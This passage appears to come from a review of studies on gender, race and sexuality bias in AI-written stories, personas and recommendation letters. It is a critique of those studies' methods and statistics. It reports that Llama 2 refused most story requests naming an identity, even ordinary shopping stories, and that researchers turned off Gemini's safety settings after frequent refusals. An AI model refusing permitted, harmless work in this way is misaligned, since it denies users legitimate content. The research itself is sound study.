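A story can convey a stereotype without any telling adjective. If a man she doesn't know guides a woman into a parking space, the reader may infer that she can't park. Huang, Brahman and colleagues (2021) tried to capture such implications in *Uncovering Implicit Gender Bias in Narratives through Commonsense Inference*. They fine-tuned GPT-2, training it further on about 98,000 short stories of everyday life. The model then wrote 9,796 stories from titles, and these stories averaged 37 words.

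The researchers took the most frequently mentioned character as the protagonist and identified that character's gender from pronouns. They then replaced all characters with neutral placeholders and passed each sentence to COMeT, a model trained to infer what an event implies about the people in it. From a sentence about someone making spaghetti for another person, COMeT inferred that the cook was friendly, wanted to feed someone and made the other person grateful.

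Of the GPT-2 stories whose protagonist had an identifiable gender, 2,078 (36 percent) were about women and 3,619 were about men. Women were the protagonists in 42 percent of the stories people wrote for the same titles. In GPT-2's stories, the protagonists' inferred traits were closer to words about intellect for men and to words about appearance for women. People's stories showed both differences, but the difference in appearance was larger in GPT-2's.

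Male and female protagonists did not differ overall in how pleasant or intense their own inferred feelings were. But female protagonists were more likely to make others feel good, and male protagonists reacted more intensely to what others did. The motives inferred for women more often concerned family, the body and sex, while those inferred for men more often concerned money, leisure, power, risk and death. Men were linked to risk and death only in GPT-2's stories, not in those written by people.

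The finding about making others feel good concerns communion and does not by itself imply that women had less agency. The intellect result conflicts with Lucy and Bamman's, perhaps because one study scored words in the text and the other scored inferences about it. COMeT may add stereotypes of its own, although it never saw the characters' names or pronouns. Huang and colleagues also trained a classifier to guess the protagonist's gender from the inferences alone, and it was right 68 percent of the time. Always guessing "male" would be right for 64 percent of these stories, so unless the test set was more evenly balanced, the inferences were of little help in predicting gender.

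### GPT-3.5 and writers on Reddit

Huang, Vishnubhotla and Rudzicz (2024), in *The GPT-WritingPrompts Dataset*, compared the chat model GPT-3.5 with people who write stories on a Reddit forum in reply to premises posted by other users. They took about 97,000 premises and 272,600 human stories from the forum. They then asked GPT-3.5 to write 500-word stories on the same premises, as a Reddit user who wanted readers to like the story. GPT-3.5 produced 206,226 stories.

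The researchers scored each protagonist on six dimensions. They took valence (negative to positive), arousal (calm or passive to excited or active) and dominance (weak to in control) from a lexicon of about 20,000 words rated by people. For power, appearance and intellect, they used word lists like those in the earlier studies. The main scores again used COMeT's inferences. For words outside the three rated lists, the scoring method agreed fairly well with people's ratings (correlations of 0.71 to 0.79), but the researchers did not check the scores of whole stories against readers' judgements.

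Huang, Vishnubhotla and Rudzicz conclude that people and GPT-3.5 show similar biases. The table uses their published averages to compare the size of the gaps between female and male protagonists in third-person stories. Each figure is the female average minus the male average, and one unit is one standard deviation across all the stories.

| Dimension | Stories by people | Stories by GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
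| Valence | +0.05 | +0.13 |
| Arousal | −0.08 | −0.13 |
| Dominance | −0.06 | −0.08 |
| Power | −0.07 | −0.15 |
| Appearance | +0.14 | +0.20 |
| Intellect | −0.04 | −0.07 |

GPT-3.5's gap is larger than people's on all six dimensions, and about twice as large for power. For dominance, the difference between the model and people could be due to rounding alone. All the gaps are small, and the researchers tested whether each gap was real but not whether the model's gaps were larger than people's.

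Stories by GPT-3.5 and by people differ much more in their overall scores than in the gaps between male and female protagonists. GPT-3.5 made protagonists of both sexes more positive and more dominant than people did. Its average heroine scored 0.37 on dominance, well above the average hero in stories by people (−0.47). A reader of only a few of the model's stories would meet capable women and might notice nothing wrong. GPT-3.5 also gave its protagonists lower arousal, but this need not mean less agency, since a surgeon can make decisions calmly.

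The study did not use paired stories like those from GPT-3, and its stories about men often started from different premises than its stories about women. GPT-3.5 usually kept the gender that a premise specified, and people did so less often. GPT-3.5's larger gaps may therefore come partly from following the premises more closely. When a premise was in the first or second person, the model mostly switched to the third person and favoured male protagonists.

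All these studies of stories also scored only main characters, so they could not detect a pattern in which women appear mainly as helpers to a male hero.

### UNESCO's comparison of three models

In 2024 UNESCO's *Challenging systematic prejudices* examined GPT-2, ChatGPT and Meta's Llama 2 for word associations, regard for women and men, and how varied the generated texts were across genders and cultures. According to NDTV's *AI Tools By OpenAI, Meta Show Sexist Stereotypes, Says UNESCO*, the texts linked women's names with words such as "home" and "children", and men's with "business" and "salary". Men in the texts worked as teachers, lawyers and doctors, while women were frequently cooks, domestic servants or prostitutes.

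Those jobs differ in status and often in authority, so the result is more direct evidence about subordinate roles than a count of adjectives. GPT-3.5 was less biased than the other two models, which is compatible with the earlier finding that its Reddit stories showed larger gaps than people's. Alignment training may explain why GPT-3.5 was less biased than GPT-2, but the two models also differ in size and training text.

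### Models trained on the novels of one decade

None of these results shows where a model's portrayal of women comes from. Madhusudan, Morabito and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Fine-Tuned LLMs are "Time Capsules" for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books* by varying the training text. They collected 593 popular novels from 1950 to 2019 and fine-tuned three models, Llama 3 70B, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Mixtral 8x7B, separately on each decade's books. Each version completed each prompt, such as "The CEO of the company I am interviewing for is", 50 times. GPT-4 sorted the answers by gender and made four mistakes in a check of 50 cases.

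Llama 3 made the CEO a woman in 8 percent of its answers after training on novels from the 1950s and in 22 percent after training on novels from the 2010s. The share of answers with a male CEO fell from 60 to 42 percent. But the increase in female CEOs was only from four to eleven answers out of 50, and the other models fit the trend less well. Gemini's share of female CEOs went from 20 to 22 percent, with a peak of 32 percent for the 2000s. Mixtral's went from 14 to 30 percent, but reached 32 percent for the 1980s and fell to 16 percent for the 2000s.

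The researchers also asked the models who cleans and maintains the house while the speaker is at work. Women's share of the answers fell from 50 to 18 percent for Llama 3, from 34 to 16 percent for Gemini and from 32 to 28 percent for Mixtral. Men's share stayed the same or fell, and more answers gave no identifiable gender. For nearly every decade, most answers from each model still described nurses as women.

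Madhusudan and colleagues argue that most of the bias comes from the books rather than from the models' design or earlier training. The similarity of the three models' answers after training on the same books is weak evidence for this, because all three had probably learned to associate nurses with women before they were trained on these novels. The comparison between decades is better evidence because it keeps the starting model the same and changes only the books. Together with the similarity between GPT-3's stories and published fiction, it supports the view that training text shapes the roles a model gives to women.

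How the books had this effect is less clear. According to the researchers, the word "CEO" does not appear in their 1950s novels, so those versions could not have learned from them how CEOs are portrayed. They presumably combined a general picture of men, women and work with what they had learned earlier.

The experiment cannot show how much of a commercial model's behaviour comes from novels, because such a model learns from a much larger mixture of text and then goes through alignment training. Further training on a few dozen bestsellers may weaken that alignment and make the books' influence look stronger than it would be in a product. The model also only had to complete sentences, so the results could show who becomes the CEO but not whether a female CEO makes any decisions in a full story.

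## Racial and sexual minorities portrayed as victims, survivors and outsiders, from 2023

Most of the story studies from 2019 to 2024 compared men with women. Researchers who examined how chat models portrayed racial and sexual minorities found warm, admiring texts more often than insults, which were few. These texts repeatedly mentioned hardship, heritage or being different. A story can portray a survivor of hardship as active or helpless, but most of these researchers counted words or themes without establishing which.

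### How Marked Personas finds its words

Linguists call a social category marked if speakers usually name it and unmarked if they take it for granted. American writers often mention that a character is Black but seldom that one is White. In *Marked Personas*, Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023) used this idea to look for stereotypes without a prepared word list. They asked models for personas, or descriptions of imagined individuals, with prompts such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself." They searched for words that distinguish each marked group's personas from those of White people and men, whom they treated as the unmarked groups.

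Simply comparing frequencies would give too much weight to rare words, since a word that appears three times in one set of texts and never in the other has an infinite ratio. Cheng and colleagues therefore used a method that Monroe and colleagues had published in 2008 for comparing political texts:

1. Count a word in the marked group's texts, in the unmarked group's texts and in a background collection, here the other texts in the dataset.
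2. Add the background count to each group's count, and the background's total number of words to each group's total. This background is the prior, which stands for how common the word is in general.
3. For each group, divide the word's new count by the number of all other words. The result is the word's odds.
4. Subtract the logarithm of the unmarked group's odds from that of the marked group's odds, and divide by the standard error, a measure of how much the difference could vary by chance.

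In short:

z = (log odds in marked texts − log odds in unmarked texts) / √(1/a + 1/b)

Here a and b are the word's counts in the two groups after step 2. A z above 1.96 is considered significant. In the following invented example, each group has 10,000 words of text and the background has 50,000.

| Word | Marked group | Unmarked group | Background | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| resilient | 30 | 5 | 25 | 2.67 |
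| beekeeper | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1.24 |
| life | 60 | 50 | 300 | 0.38 |

For "resilient", the odds are 55 to 59,945 in the marked group and 30 to 59,970 in the unmarked one. Only this word passes, because "beekeeper" is too rare to support a conclusion and "life" is common everywhere.

For a group such as Black women, a word must pass a test against the personas of White people and another against those of men. With so many words tested, some will pass by chance, and the published lists include "the" for Middle Eastern personas and "could" for White ones. Two other statistical methods picked out many of the same words, so the lists as a whole are unlikely to be due to chance. But the method counts words without regard to their order, so it can detect that "strength" is typical of a group's personas but not whether anyone in them uses strength.

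### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 compared with people

Cheng and colleagues collected 2,700 personas in December 2022 and May 2023. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each wrote 90 personas for every combination of five racial or ethnic groups and three genders (man, woman and nonbinary). The human-written texts came from an earlier study in which Black and White Americans described themselves, first as they were and then as if they belonged to the other group.

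The models' personas contained a larger share of words from existing lists of stereotypes about Black and White people than the human-written personas did. The paper concludes from this that the models stereotype more than people do, but the evidence is weak. The models used only the inoffensive words on the list of Black stereotypes, such as "tall" and "athletic", and never "violent" or "lazy", while people used a wider range. GPT-3.5 used more of the Black-stereotype words for White personas than for Black ones, because it called White men tall and athletic too.

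The marked words for Black personas included "strength", "powerful", "community" and "resilience". Those for Asian women included "petite" and "delicate", and those for nonbinary people included "identity", "norms" and "expectations". The words for white personas mainly described hair, eyes and skin, and those for men mainly described beards, jeans and sports. "Resilient" and "resilience" appeared mostly in personas of Black women and other women of colour. Almost all of this language was positive, with an average sentiment of 0.83 for GPT-4 and 0.93 for GPT-3.5 on a scale from −1 to 1.

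The researchers also generated 30 stories for each of the 15 groups. "Determined", "dreams" and "worked hard" distinguished stories about marked groups, especially women of colour. Apart from the groups' names, only neutral words such as "town" and "shop" distinguished stories about unmarked groups.

### Why praise for resilience can be a problem

Calling someone resilient implies that something has hurt them. Cheng and colleagues argue that if models say it mainly about Black women, they present hardship as part of being a Black woman. The praise also draws attention to her character rather than to what she endured, as if the remedy for poverty or discrimination were personal strength. The researchers cite studies that link the "Strong Black Woman" ideal to psychological distress, poor health and suicidal behaviour.

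The first part of the argument is persuasive because it depends on a difference between groups. A reader may fairly ask why the Black heroine has to be resilient while the White one runs a shop. The health evidence is less relevant because it concerns women who live under an expectation of strength, and the study did not test whether reading such personas adds to that expectation.

The argument also does not establish that these portrayals lack agency. In GPT-3.5's texts, "independent" was a distinguishing word only for women, and "leader" and "powerful" only for Black personas. Cheng and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's efforts to reduce bias produced these reversals, and object that mentioning independence only for women implies that it is unusual in them. Their objection to the wording is reasonable, but a researcher who counted agentic adjectives in the same texts might well conclude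 that the models favoured Black people and women.

### Race in later models

*A Tale of Two Identities* (Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5, using responses from May 2025. In the study, 126 Americans answered six questions about themselves, including their values, skills and average day. Each model then played a counterpart of each person and answered the same questions at four levels of demographic detail, from race alone to a full profile with age, gender, occupation, nationality and relationship status, which produced 1,512 personas.

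The words that most distinguished Black personas from White ones included "resilience", "justice" and "uplift", along with "atlanta" and "jazz". The top words for Native American personas included "ancestor", "elders" and "wisdom", and those for Hispanic personas included "abuela" (grandmother), "salsa" and "roots". White personas mentioned hiking, husbands and work. The researchers say that the models associate minorities with hardship, but outside the Black personas the top words mostly concern heritage. This is stronger evidence that the models portray these groups as culturally different than as victims.

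The personas were again more cheerful than real people. Personas of Hispanic people had an average sentiment of 0.81, compared with 0.48 for texts by Hispanic participants. The personas were also more alike, by a measure of how much the texts about one group differ from each other. When the prompt specified only race, White personas scored 1.68, Asian personas 1.11 and Native American personas 1.10. Real people's answers scored between 1.86 and 1.97 in all five groups.

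The comparison with people is not quite fair, because the models received instructions such as "You are a 32-year-old Black woman", while the survey asked people to describe themselves without drawing attention to race. People given the same instructions might also mention race more. But the prompts for White personas named race too, so the difference between White and minority personas needs another explanation. The audit measures vocabulary, tone and variety, but not agency.

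*Yet another algorithmic bias* (Bonil, Hashiguti and colleagues, 2025) analysed 82 whole stories, 48 in Portuguese and 34 in English, written in 2024 by seven versions of GPT-4, LLaMa 3 and Sabiá, a Portuguese-language model. The prompt was "Write a short story about a Black/white woman". It found that stories about Black women centred on ancestry, resilience and inspiring others. In one, white strangers insult Ana and throw stones at her, and she answers them with her head held high. Stories about white women centred on self-discovery, belonging and new beginnings. In one, Emily leaves her office job, studies art and begins to feel like a complete person.

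Bonil and colleagues conclude that the models leave Black women no room for social change or individual agency, but their examples suggest a narrower conclusion. Ana confronts her attackers, and in other stories Black women teach, fight for equality and prepare the next generation. They act at least as forcefully as Emily does. But they seem to lack the freedom to act for reasons unrelated to race, or to leave their past behind as the white women do. A verb lexicon would not detect this important difference. The researchers also do not report how many stories fit each theme, so the contrast rests on their reading of a small collection.

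The researchers then asked the models to find and remove bias in the stories. One model flagged the phrase "Atlantic breeze" because it might exclude readers who did not know that coast. The rewrites mostly paraphrased the passages the researchers had objected to.

### Gay, lesbian, bisexual, trans and nonbinary characters

Ostrow and Lopez (2025), in *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities*, used the stereotype content model, a psychological theory that describes stereotypes by how warm and how competent people consider a group. Warmth resembles communion. Competence includes some agentic traits, such as "assertive", "decisive" and "independent", as well as traits related to ability, such as "intelligent" and "skillful".

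In August 2024, 97 people and three models (GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.5 Flash and the smallest LLaMA 2 chat model) answered a survey about how society views seven groups: women, men, nonbinary people, gay men, lesbians, bisexual people and heterosexual people. Because the questions were about society's views rather than the respondent's own, a model's stereotyped answer might have been accurate. The human respondents rated men highest on competence and women highest on warmth, and described nonbinary and bisexual people most negatively overall. GPT-3.5 and LLaMA 2 ranked the groups in broadly the same way but rated them all more favourably, while Gemini's answers differed more from the human ones.

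The researchers also collected 50 descriptions and stories for each group. Most groups received more words for warmth than for competence, and the groups' relative competence roughly matched the survey. Ostrow and Lopez describe these numerical results as subtler than the survey's, and they base their argument more on the content of the stories. In one, people whisper about a nonbinary character and give them sideways glances. A lesbian faces discrimination throughout her life, and villagers call a bisexual character a deviant and a threat to their morals. In these passages, the characters are the objects of other people's actions.

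The competence score would be a poor measure of such scenes. Words like "brave" and "resilient" count towards competence, so a story about persecution can raise the score of the person persecuted. Because the dictionary combines agency with ability, a high score doesn't show whether a character makes any decisions. Ostrow and Lopez also switched off Gemini's safety settings after it refused about a third of the prompts. They report that this made little difference to its responses to the prompts it had already answered, but an ordinary user might have received a refusal instead of some of these stories.

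Bonil and colleagues describe a similar result from Fitzsimons, Gerber and Long (2025), who asked models to write college admission essays. When the applicant was trans or nonbinary, the essays tended to focus on suffering, struggle and trauma. The newer model o1 wrote richer and more emotionally complex essays than GPT-3.5.

Ostrow and Lopez predicted that their findings would hold for newer models, and *Unequal Voices* (Ghosal, Gupta and Srikumar, 2025) offers some support. The study tested gpt-oss-120b, Llama 3.3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3.5 in everyday situations such as talking to a landlord, a doctor or a friend, and collected 18,600 texts for each model in each of five settings. It compared queer identities both with plain "man", "woman" or "person" and with explicit labels such as "straight woman" and "cis man". (A cis person's gender identity matches the sex recorded at birth.) The second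 comparison tests whether models dwell on identity simply because the prompt names one.

The topics differed significantly in both comparisons. Gemma's answer about holiday plans described a small family gathering when its persona was a cis man. When the persona was a gay man, the answer included a complaint that an aunt had asked whether his boyfriend was "just a friend". Doctors' conversations with queer patients turned disproportionately to sexual health or medical transition. Ghosal and colleagues removed the identity terms from a sample of texts by Gemma and Llama and asked LGBTQ+ readers to guess the speaker's identity. The researchers estimate that the identity was still evident in 38 percent of Gemma's texts for queer personas and 74 percent of Llama's.

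The pattern was much weaker in recommendation letters, where the groups shared many themes. The models can therefore write about a queer person without making queerness the subject, at least when the task gives them another subject. This study measures topics rather than agency, and the gay man with the tactless aunt is no less active than the cis man planning dinner.

### When identity becomes a topic to avoid

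A model can also avoid writing stereotyped stories by refusing the request. Devinney, Björklund and Björklund (2024), in *We Don't Talk About That*, gave Llama 2 prompts such as "Write a story about a trans woman going shopping". The model wholly or partly refused 55.4 percent of the prompts that named an identity. It refused 3.9 percent of those about "someone" or "a person", and all the prompts it refused in this group asked about a loser or someone without talent.

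Llama 2's refusals also affected dominant groups. The model refused 9.8 percent of prompts about "a man" but 92.2 percent of those about "a white Christian". It answered prompts about trans people more often than prompts about cis people, and prompts about Black men more often than prompts about white men. Devinney and colleagues infer that training had made the model less likely to discuss identity at all, and that dominant groups triggered refusals because people so rarely label them. Refusing to write even a story about a shopping trip treats the shopper as a risky subject. Refusals also distort any later count of roles, because researchers see only the stories the model wrote.

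In the stories that Llama 2 did write, trans women worried about harassment or acceptance, while other women worried about things like work presentations. The stories often ended by presenting trans people as inspiring reminders to be true to oneself. The researchers based these observations on a close reading of 25 texts for each gender category, and they warn that some of the associations may come from the prompts.

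Their second model, the Swedish GPT-SW3, showed no comparable reluctance. They generated 2,700 short texts about Black, white and Arab characters and examined those that described violence. Where the text did not say that both parties were of the same race, the main character was the attacker in about 85 percent of texts about Black people, 65 percent of those about white people and 69 percent of those about Arabs. This is one of the few counts in this literature of who does what to whom. The Black characters in these texts have plenty of agency, but mostly as attackers, so a higher agency score would not be an improvement here.

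### Migrants as feared, fearful or protected

Research has often found that news coverage portrays male migrants as threats and female migrants as vulnerable. In *Who is feared and who is protected?*, Dolunay and Arpalıklı (2026) tested whether OpenAI's gpt-5.6-terra repeats this pattern. On 27 August 2026, they used it to generate 900 six-sentence texts about 18 situations, from a promotion to a ticket dispute, in English, Turkish, Chinese, Russian and Arabic. Each situation had two prompts per language, which differed only in saying "adult woman migrant" or "adult man migrant", and the model answered each prompt five times.

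The researchers checked each text for words from lists covering ten categories. The table shows four of the seven main comparisons, each limited to the situations where the category was most relevant. It also shows the threat category across all 900 texts.

| Category | Texts about men | Texts about women |
|---|---|---|
| Agency and competence | 94.7% | 97.3% |
| Vulnerability | 76.0% | 81.3% |
| Fear and anxiety | 80.0% | 85.3% |
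| Care and support | 100.0% | 98.7% |
| Threat and suspicion | 36.0% | 26.9% |

None of the seven main comparisons showed a significant gender difference, but some margins of error allow for gaps of about 20 percentage points. The agency measure could also hardly have shown a difference, because nearly every text passed. A text needed only one word such as "determination" or "achievement", even if the migrant succeeded only because others stepped in, and the situations made such words likely: finishing a language course, winning a promotion and helping another migrant.

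The difference in threat words was significant after correction for the number of categories, although the researchers treat it as exploratory. It does not show that the model portrayed men as more dangerous, because the word count includes denials as well as accusations. In the ticket dispute, 29 of 50 texts explicitly denied that the migrant was a threat. Some Chinese texts likewise counted as showing vulnerability because they said that a woman was not helpless. Dolunay and Arpalıklı call such denials "counter-framing" and leave open whether they reassure readers or merely remind them of the stereotype.

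The audit had no texts about non-migrants, so it cannot show whether the model gives migrants less agency than other people. It also named no nationality. Dolunay and Arpalıklı report that *Representational Harms in LLM-Generated Narratives Against Global Majority Nationalities* (Nguyen, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) did find subordinated portrayals when it examined national origin.

### Accurate hardship and active survivors

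One reply is that minorities do face more hardship, and that stories which left it out would be false. There is evidence that models can also understate hardship. *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles* (2026) found that when models wrote social media posts as people with disabilities, they produced idealised portrayals that misrepresented the challenges such people face. Bonil and colleagues accept that both of their story patterns may match the lives of real women, but object to how regularly the models use them.

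Ghosal and colleagues propose a workable standard. They accept differences that reflect a documented disparity relevant to the request, such as more discrimination in a story about the problems of queer employees in India, but object when a neutral question about holidays or a sore throat produces the same theme. By this standard, the strongest findings come from neutral prompts. Findings are weaker when the prompt tells a model to imagine being a Black woman and describe herself, because it partly asks for an answer about being Black. No study establishes how often hardship should appear.

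Readers who have commented on these stories often did not want them, though others may. In *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025), trans and nonbinary participants criticised ChatGPT's nonbinary characters as stereotyped and condescending, and one objected to "reducing the identity of a non-binary person to a struggle". A story could include the struggle without reducing the character to it.

The other reply is that survivors act, but this is hard to settle by counting words. In an invented story, a landlord evicts Noor after learning that she is a lesbian. In one ending, she organises the other tenants, takes him to court and wins. In another, a neighbour persuades him to change his mind while Noor waits, and everyone admires her resilience. Because both versions contain discrimination, courage and a happy outcome, the marked-words method might well select the same words from each. The second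 might even score higher on a competence dictionary because it praises her.

To tell them apart, a researcher has to record who solves the problem. *Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change* (2026) examines who resolves the central conflict in model-written stories about older people, but none of the studies of race, sexuality or migration described here did so systematically. The Swedish count of attackers and victims comes closest, but covers only violence. Ostrow and Lopez, and Dolunay and Arpalıklı, counted some agentic words, while the others measured vocabulary, tone or theme. These studies therefore provide much better evidence that models confine minorities to a narrow range of stories than that the people in those stories do less.

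## Recommendation letters by chat models, from 2023

A recommendation letter is easier to test than a story because it has one subject, the genre calls for praise, and matched prompts are easy to write. Within months of ChatGPT's release in late 2022, people were drafting such letters with it, and some physicians hoped it would help. Leung, Sagar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI Mitigate Bias in Writing Letters of Recommendation?*, suggested that models could reduce biased wording as well as save time. They added that the aim was not to stop describing women as caring, since all doctors should be caring.

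### Kelly and Joseph

Wan and colleagues ran one of the first tests in 2023. In a preliminary experiment, they asked ChatGPT (the GPT-3.5 version) for detailed reference letters, giving it only a name, gender, age and occupation. The candidate was either Kelly, described as female, or Joseph, described as male, with an age from 20 to 60 and one of twelve occupations, such as student, chef or athlete. They generated one letter for each combination, 120 in total.

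They compared the letters with an odds ratio. Suppose that men's letters contain 10,000 adjectives, of which 20 are "warm", and that women's letters also contain 10,000, of which 50 are "warm". (These counts are invented.) The odds of "warm" are 20 to 9,980 for men and 50 to 9,950 for women:

odds ratio = (20 / 9,980) / (50 / 9,950) ≈ 0.40

The ratio is above 1 for words more typical of men's letters and below 1 for words more typical of women's. Because 120 letters are too few to compare single words, Wan and colleagues pooled the words into nine lists. The ratio was 1.18 for agentic words, 0.91 for communal words, 1.07 for leadership and 1.08 for ability. At a ratio of 1.18, if a 300-word letter for Kelly had 6 agentic words, a letter of the same length for Joseph would have about 7.

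Wan and colleagues call these differences significant, but they give the ratios without margins of error. The test also used only one name for each gender, so it can't distinguish the effect of gender from the effect of the name Kelly.

### The same biography for a man and a woman

The main experiment was closer to how people use chatbots. Wan and colleagues took Wikipedia biographies of performers, writers, chefs, athletes and others, picked two paragraphs from each, and made a male and a female version by swapping names and pronouns. They told the model that it was a prestigious member of the person's profession and asked it for a recommendation letter based on the biography.

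ChatGPT produced 6,028 letters, half for each gender. Alpaca, a small open model from Stanford, produced 4,228 usable ones. The researchers dropped two other open models, Vicuna and StableLM, because they wrote usable letters only 8 and 25 percent of the time.

The program swapped names crudely. One of Alpaca's letters recommends Christoph Walters, an actor "best known for his role as Shug Walters" in *The Color Purple*. Shug is a female character, and the program had evidently replaced her surname along with the performer's. A model may recognise whose career such a biography describes, or try to resolve the mismatch, so these pairs differ in more than gender.

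The best-known result was the lists of adjectives and nouns with the most extreme odds ratios. Scientific American's *ChatGPT Replicates Gender Bias in Recommendation Letters* reported that ChatGPT used "expert" and "integrity" for men and "beauty" and "delight" for women. The lists do contain those words, but they also contain "kind", "generous" and "charming" for men, and "trailblazer", "force" and "icon" for women. Alpaca's list for men includes "orange". Plain odds ratios exaggerate differences in the use of rare words, and Wan and colleagues did not apply the correction used in *Marked Personas*.

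Their tests of style are stronger. They used separate classifiers to calculate the percentage of sentences in each letter that were formal, positive or agentic. They had trained the agency classifier on about 600 biographies that ChatGPT had rewritten in an agentic or a communal style. It had to label every sentence agentic or communal, even a plain statement of where someone had worked. They then divided the difference between the averages for men and women by its standard error to get a t value.

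With thousands of letters, even a small difference gives a large t. Multiplying t by √(2/n), where n is the number of letters per gender, converts it to the difference in standard deviations. For agency in ChatGPT's letters, the difference is 10.47 × √(2/3,014), or 0.27. The table gives the same calculation for the other tests, assuming that Alpaca's usable letters were split evenly between men and women.

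| Measure | ChatGPT: t | ChatGPT: gap | Alpaca: t | Alpaca: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formality | 1.48 | 0.04 | 3.04 | 0.09 |
| Positivity | 5.93 | 0.15 | 1.47 | 0.05 |
| Agency | 10.47 | 0.27 | 8.42 | 0.26 |

All six gaps favour men. Wan and colleagues count them all as significant, but they accept p-values up to 0.1 and appear to have tested in one direction only. By the usual standard (p below 0.05, tested in both directions), ChatGPT's gap in formality and Alpaca's in positivity would not be significant. The gaps in agency would be significant by any common standard, but they are modest. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen letter for a man would be more agentic than a randomly chosen letter for a woman about 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no gap.

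### What the models made up

The two letters in a pair started from the same facts, so any gap between them had to come from which facts the model selected, how it phrased them or what it added. Wan and colleagues examined the additions by checking each sentence of a letter against the whole biography, using a model trained to classify whether one text follows from another. They counted a sentence as hallucinated, meaning invented, if it did not follow from the biography.

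By this definition, most praise is invented, because no Wikipedia biography implies that someone is "a joy to work with". A model writing as a colleague also has to invent having known the person. In the examples that Wan and colleagues print, the invented details about women include an "easygoing nature" and an "infectious personality", while those about men include "natural talent" and "professionalism".

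Wan and colleagues then tested whether the bias was worse in the sentences the models invented. They checked whether these sentences were less agentic than the letters as a whole for women, and more agentic for men. The invented sentences about women were less agentic for both ChatGPT (p = 3 × 10⁻¹²) and Alpaca, and the researchers conclude that the models amplify gender bias when they invent details.

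Their own figures weaken this conclusion. For men, the same test gave a p-value of 1.00 for both models. In a one-directional test, a value that close to 1 means the difference ran clearly the other way, so the invented sentences about men were also less agentic than the men's letters as a whole. For formality and positivity too, the invented sentences differed from the full letters in the same direction for both sexes. This is probably because the invented sentences are mostly about personality and the rest are mostly about careers. Showing amplification would require evidence that agency fell further for women than for men, and the published p-values do not establish whether it did.

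Facts that a model invents about an applicant could matter more than a slightly warmer tone, because a reader would notice a missing qualification sooner. *The Silicon Ceiling* (2024) had GPT write résumés for people with different names and found that women's résumés listed jobs requiring or reflecting less experience than men's. A referee who knows the applicant could correct both the facts and the tone, but only an invented fact is clearly an error.

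### Six prompts and 200 names

Kaplan, Palitsky and colleagues (2024), in *What's in a Name?*, used many more names and several kinds of request. They preregistered their three studies, publishing their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance. In May and June 2023, research assistants collected 1,400 letters from ChatGPT-3.5. They typed each request by hand in a fresh private browser session, because automated access might have given different results from ordinary use.

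The first study used 100 popular American men's names, 100 popular women's names and three prompts. One prompt asked for a letter for a research position, which the researchers considered neutral. The others asked for letters for an early career award, to evoke achievement, and a "kind colleague award", to evoke communion. The prompts included no pronouns or facts about the applicant. The second study repeated this with longer, 17-word prompts. In the third, ChatGPT wrote 100 letters for Mary and 100 for James using the early career prompt.

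Kaplan and colleagues scored the letters with Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a commercial program widely used in research on letters written by people. LIWC calculates the percentage of a text's words that match each of its dictionaries, which are word lists for categories such as achievement and emotion. The researchers used 22 built-in measures and added six dictionaries, including one for agentic and one for communal language, with words taken from a review of bias in letters for medical posts.

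LIWC ignores context, and the added dictionaries are broad. The agentic dictionary includes "excel" and "leader", and a later study that reused it also lists "excellent", so "She gave excellent support to her seniors" would count toward agency. The communal dictionary includes "conscientious", which describes how someone works rather than how warm they are.

The table shows which names received significantly more agentic or communal words, after a correction for multiple tests that limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results.

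| Letter for | More agentic words | More communal words |
|---|---|---|
| A research position | no difference | no difference |
| A research position in Colorado | no difference | no difference |
| An early career award | men | no difference |
| An award for an outstanding biological scientist | women | women |
| A kind colleague award | men | women |
| An award for a hardworking and compassionate colleague | women | women |
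| An early career award (Mary and James only) | Mary | Mary |

ChatGPT-3.5 used more communal words for women's names in three of the six prompts, and for men's names in none. It used more agentic words for women's names as often as it did for men's. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the model reproduced stereotypes about women more readily than those about men.

They consider whether longer prompts reversed the agentic result, but those prompts also changed the subject. The early career award became an award for "career achievement and innovation", and the model may repeat such words from the prompt in its letter. Length cannot explain the result for Mary and James, because that study used the same prompt as the first. Women's names had received fewer agentic words in the first study, yet Mary received more than James. An experiment with one name per gender, such as Kelly and Joseph, can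 therefore give the opposite result to one with a hundred.

The use of agentic language also varied more among letters for Mary than among letters for James. A user who asks for only one letter may get one that is unlike the average.

The largest and most consistent difference was in clout, a LIWC score meant to reflect confident, high-status writing. Letters for women's names scored higher in five of the six prompts. Kaplan and colleagues interpret this as a paternalistic tone, in which a superior vouches for a woman. The difference could also come from how LIWC calculates clout. It adds "we", "you" and social words, which include "he" and "she", and subtracts "I", negations and a few other categories. A letter that says "she" where another repeats "Nicholas" would therefore score higher without any change in tone. Letters for women's names contained more personal pronouns in four of the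 six prompts.

Some familiar faults of letters written by people hardly appeared. Kaplan and colleagues planned to compare emotional tone but dropped the comparison because nearly every letter scored close to the maximum. A model that praises everyone is unlikely to produce the faint praise and omissions that Trix and Psenka found in letters for women in the 1990s.

### ChatGPT-5.0 and surgical residency

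Mao and colleagues used the same software and the same agentic and communal dictionaries to study a newer model. They wrote 30 descriptions of an applicant for residency (specialist training) in orthopaedic surgery and of the applicant's relationship with the referee. Each had two versions, one about Hannah with "she" and one about Eric with "he". On 7 October 2025, they entered all 60 prompts into ChatGPT-5.0 with its memory of earlier chats switched off. Two weeks later, they repeated the experiment with the neutral name Alex, so that only the pronouns differed.

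The table shows the average percentage of words in six categories: agentic and communal words, and every category that differed significantly in either run.

| Category | Eric | Hannah | p | Alex, "he" | Alex, "she" | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic | 2.15 | 2.11 | 0.76 | 2.10 | 2.18 | 0.56 |
| Communal | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| Auxiliary verbs | 4.17 | 4.67 | 0.045 | 4.35 | 4.32 | 0.90 |
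| Communication | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.047 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| Personal pronouns | 9.82 | 10.48 | 0.005 | 9.84 | 9.86 | 0.92 |
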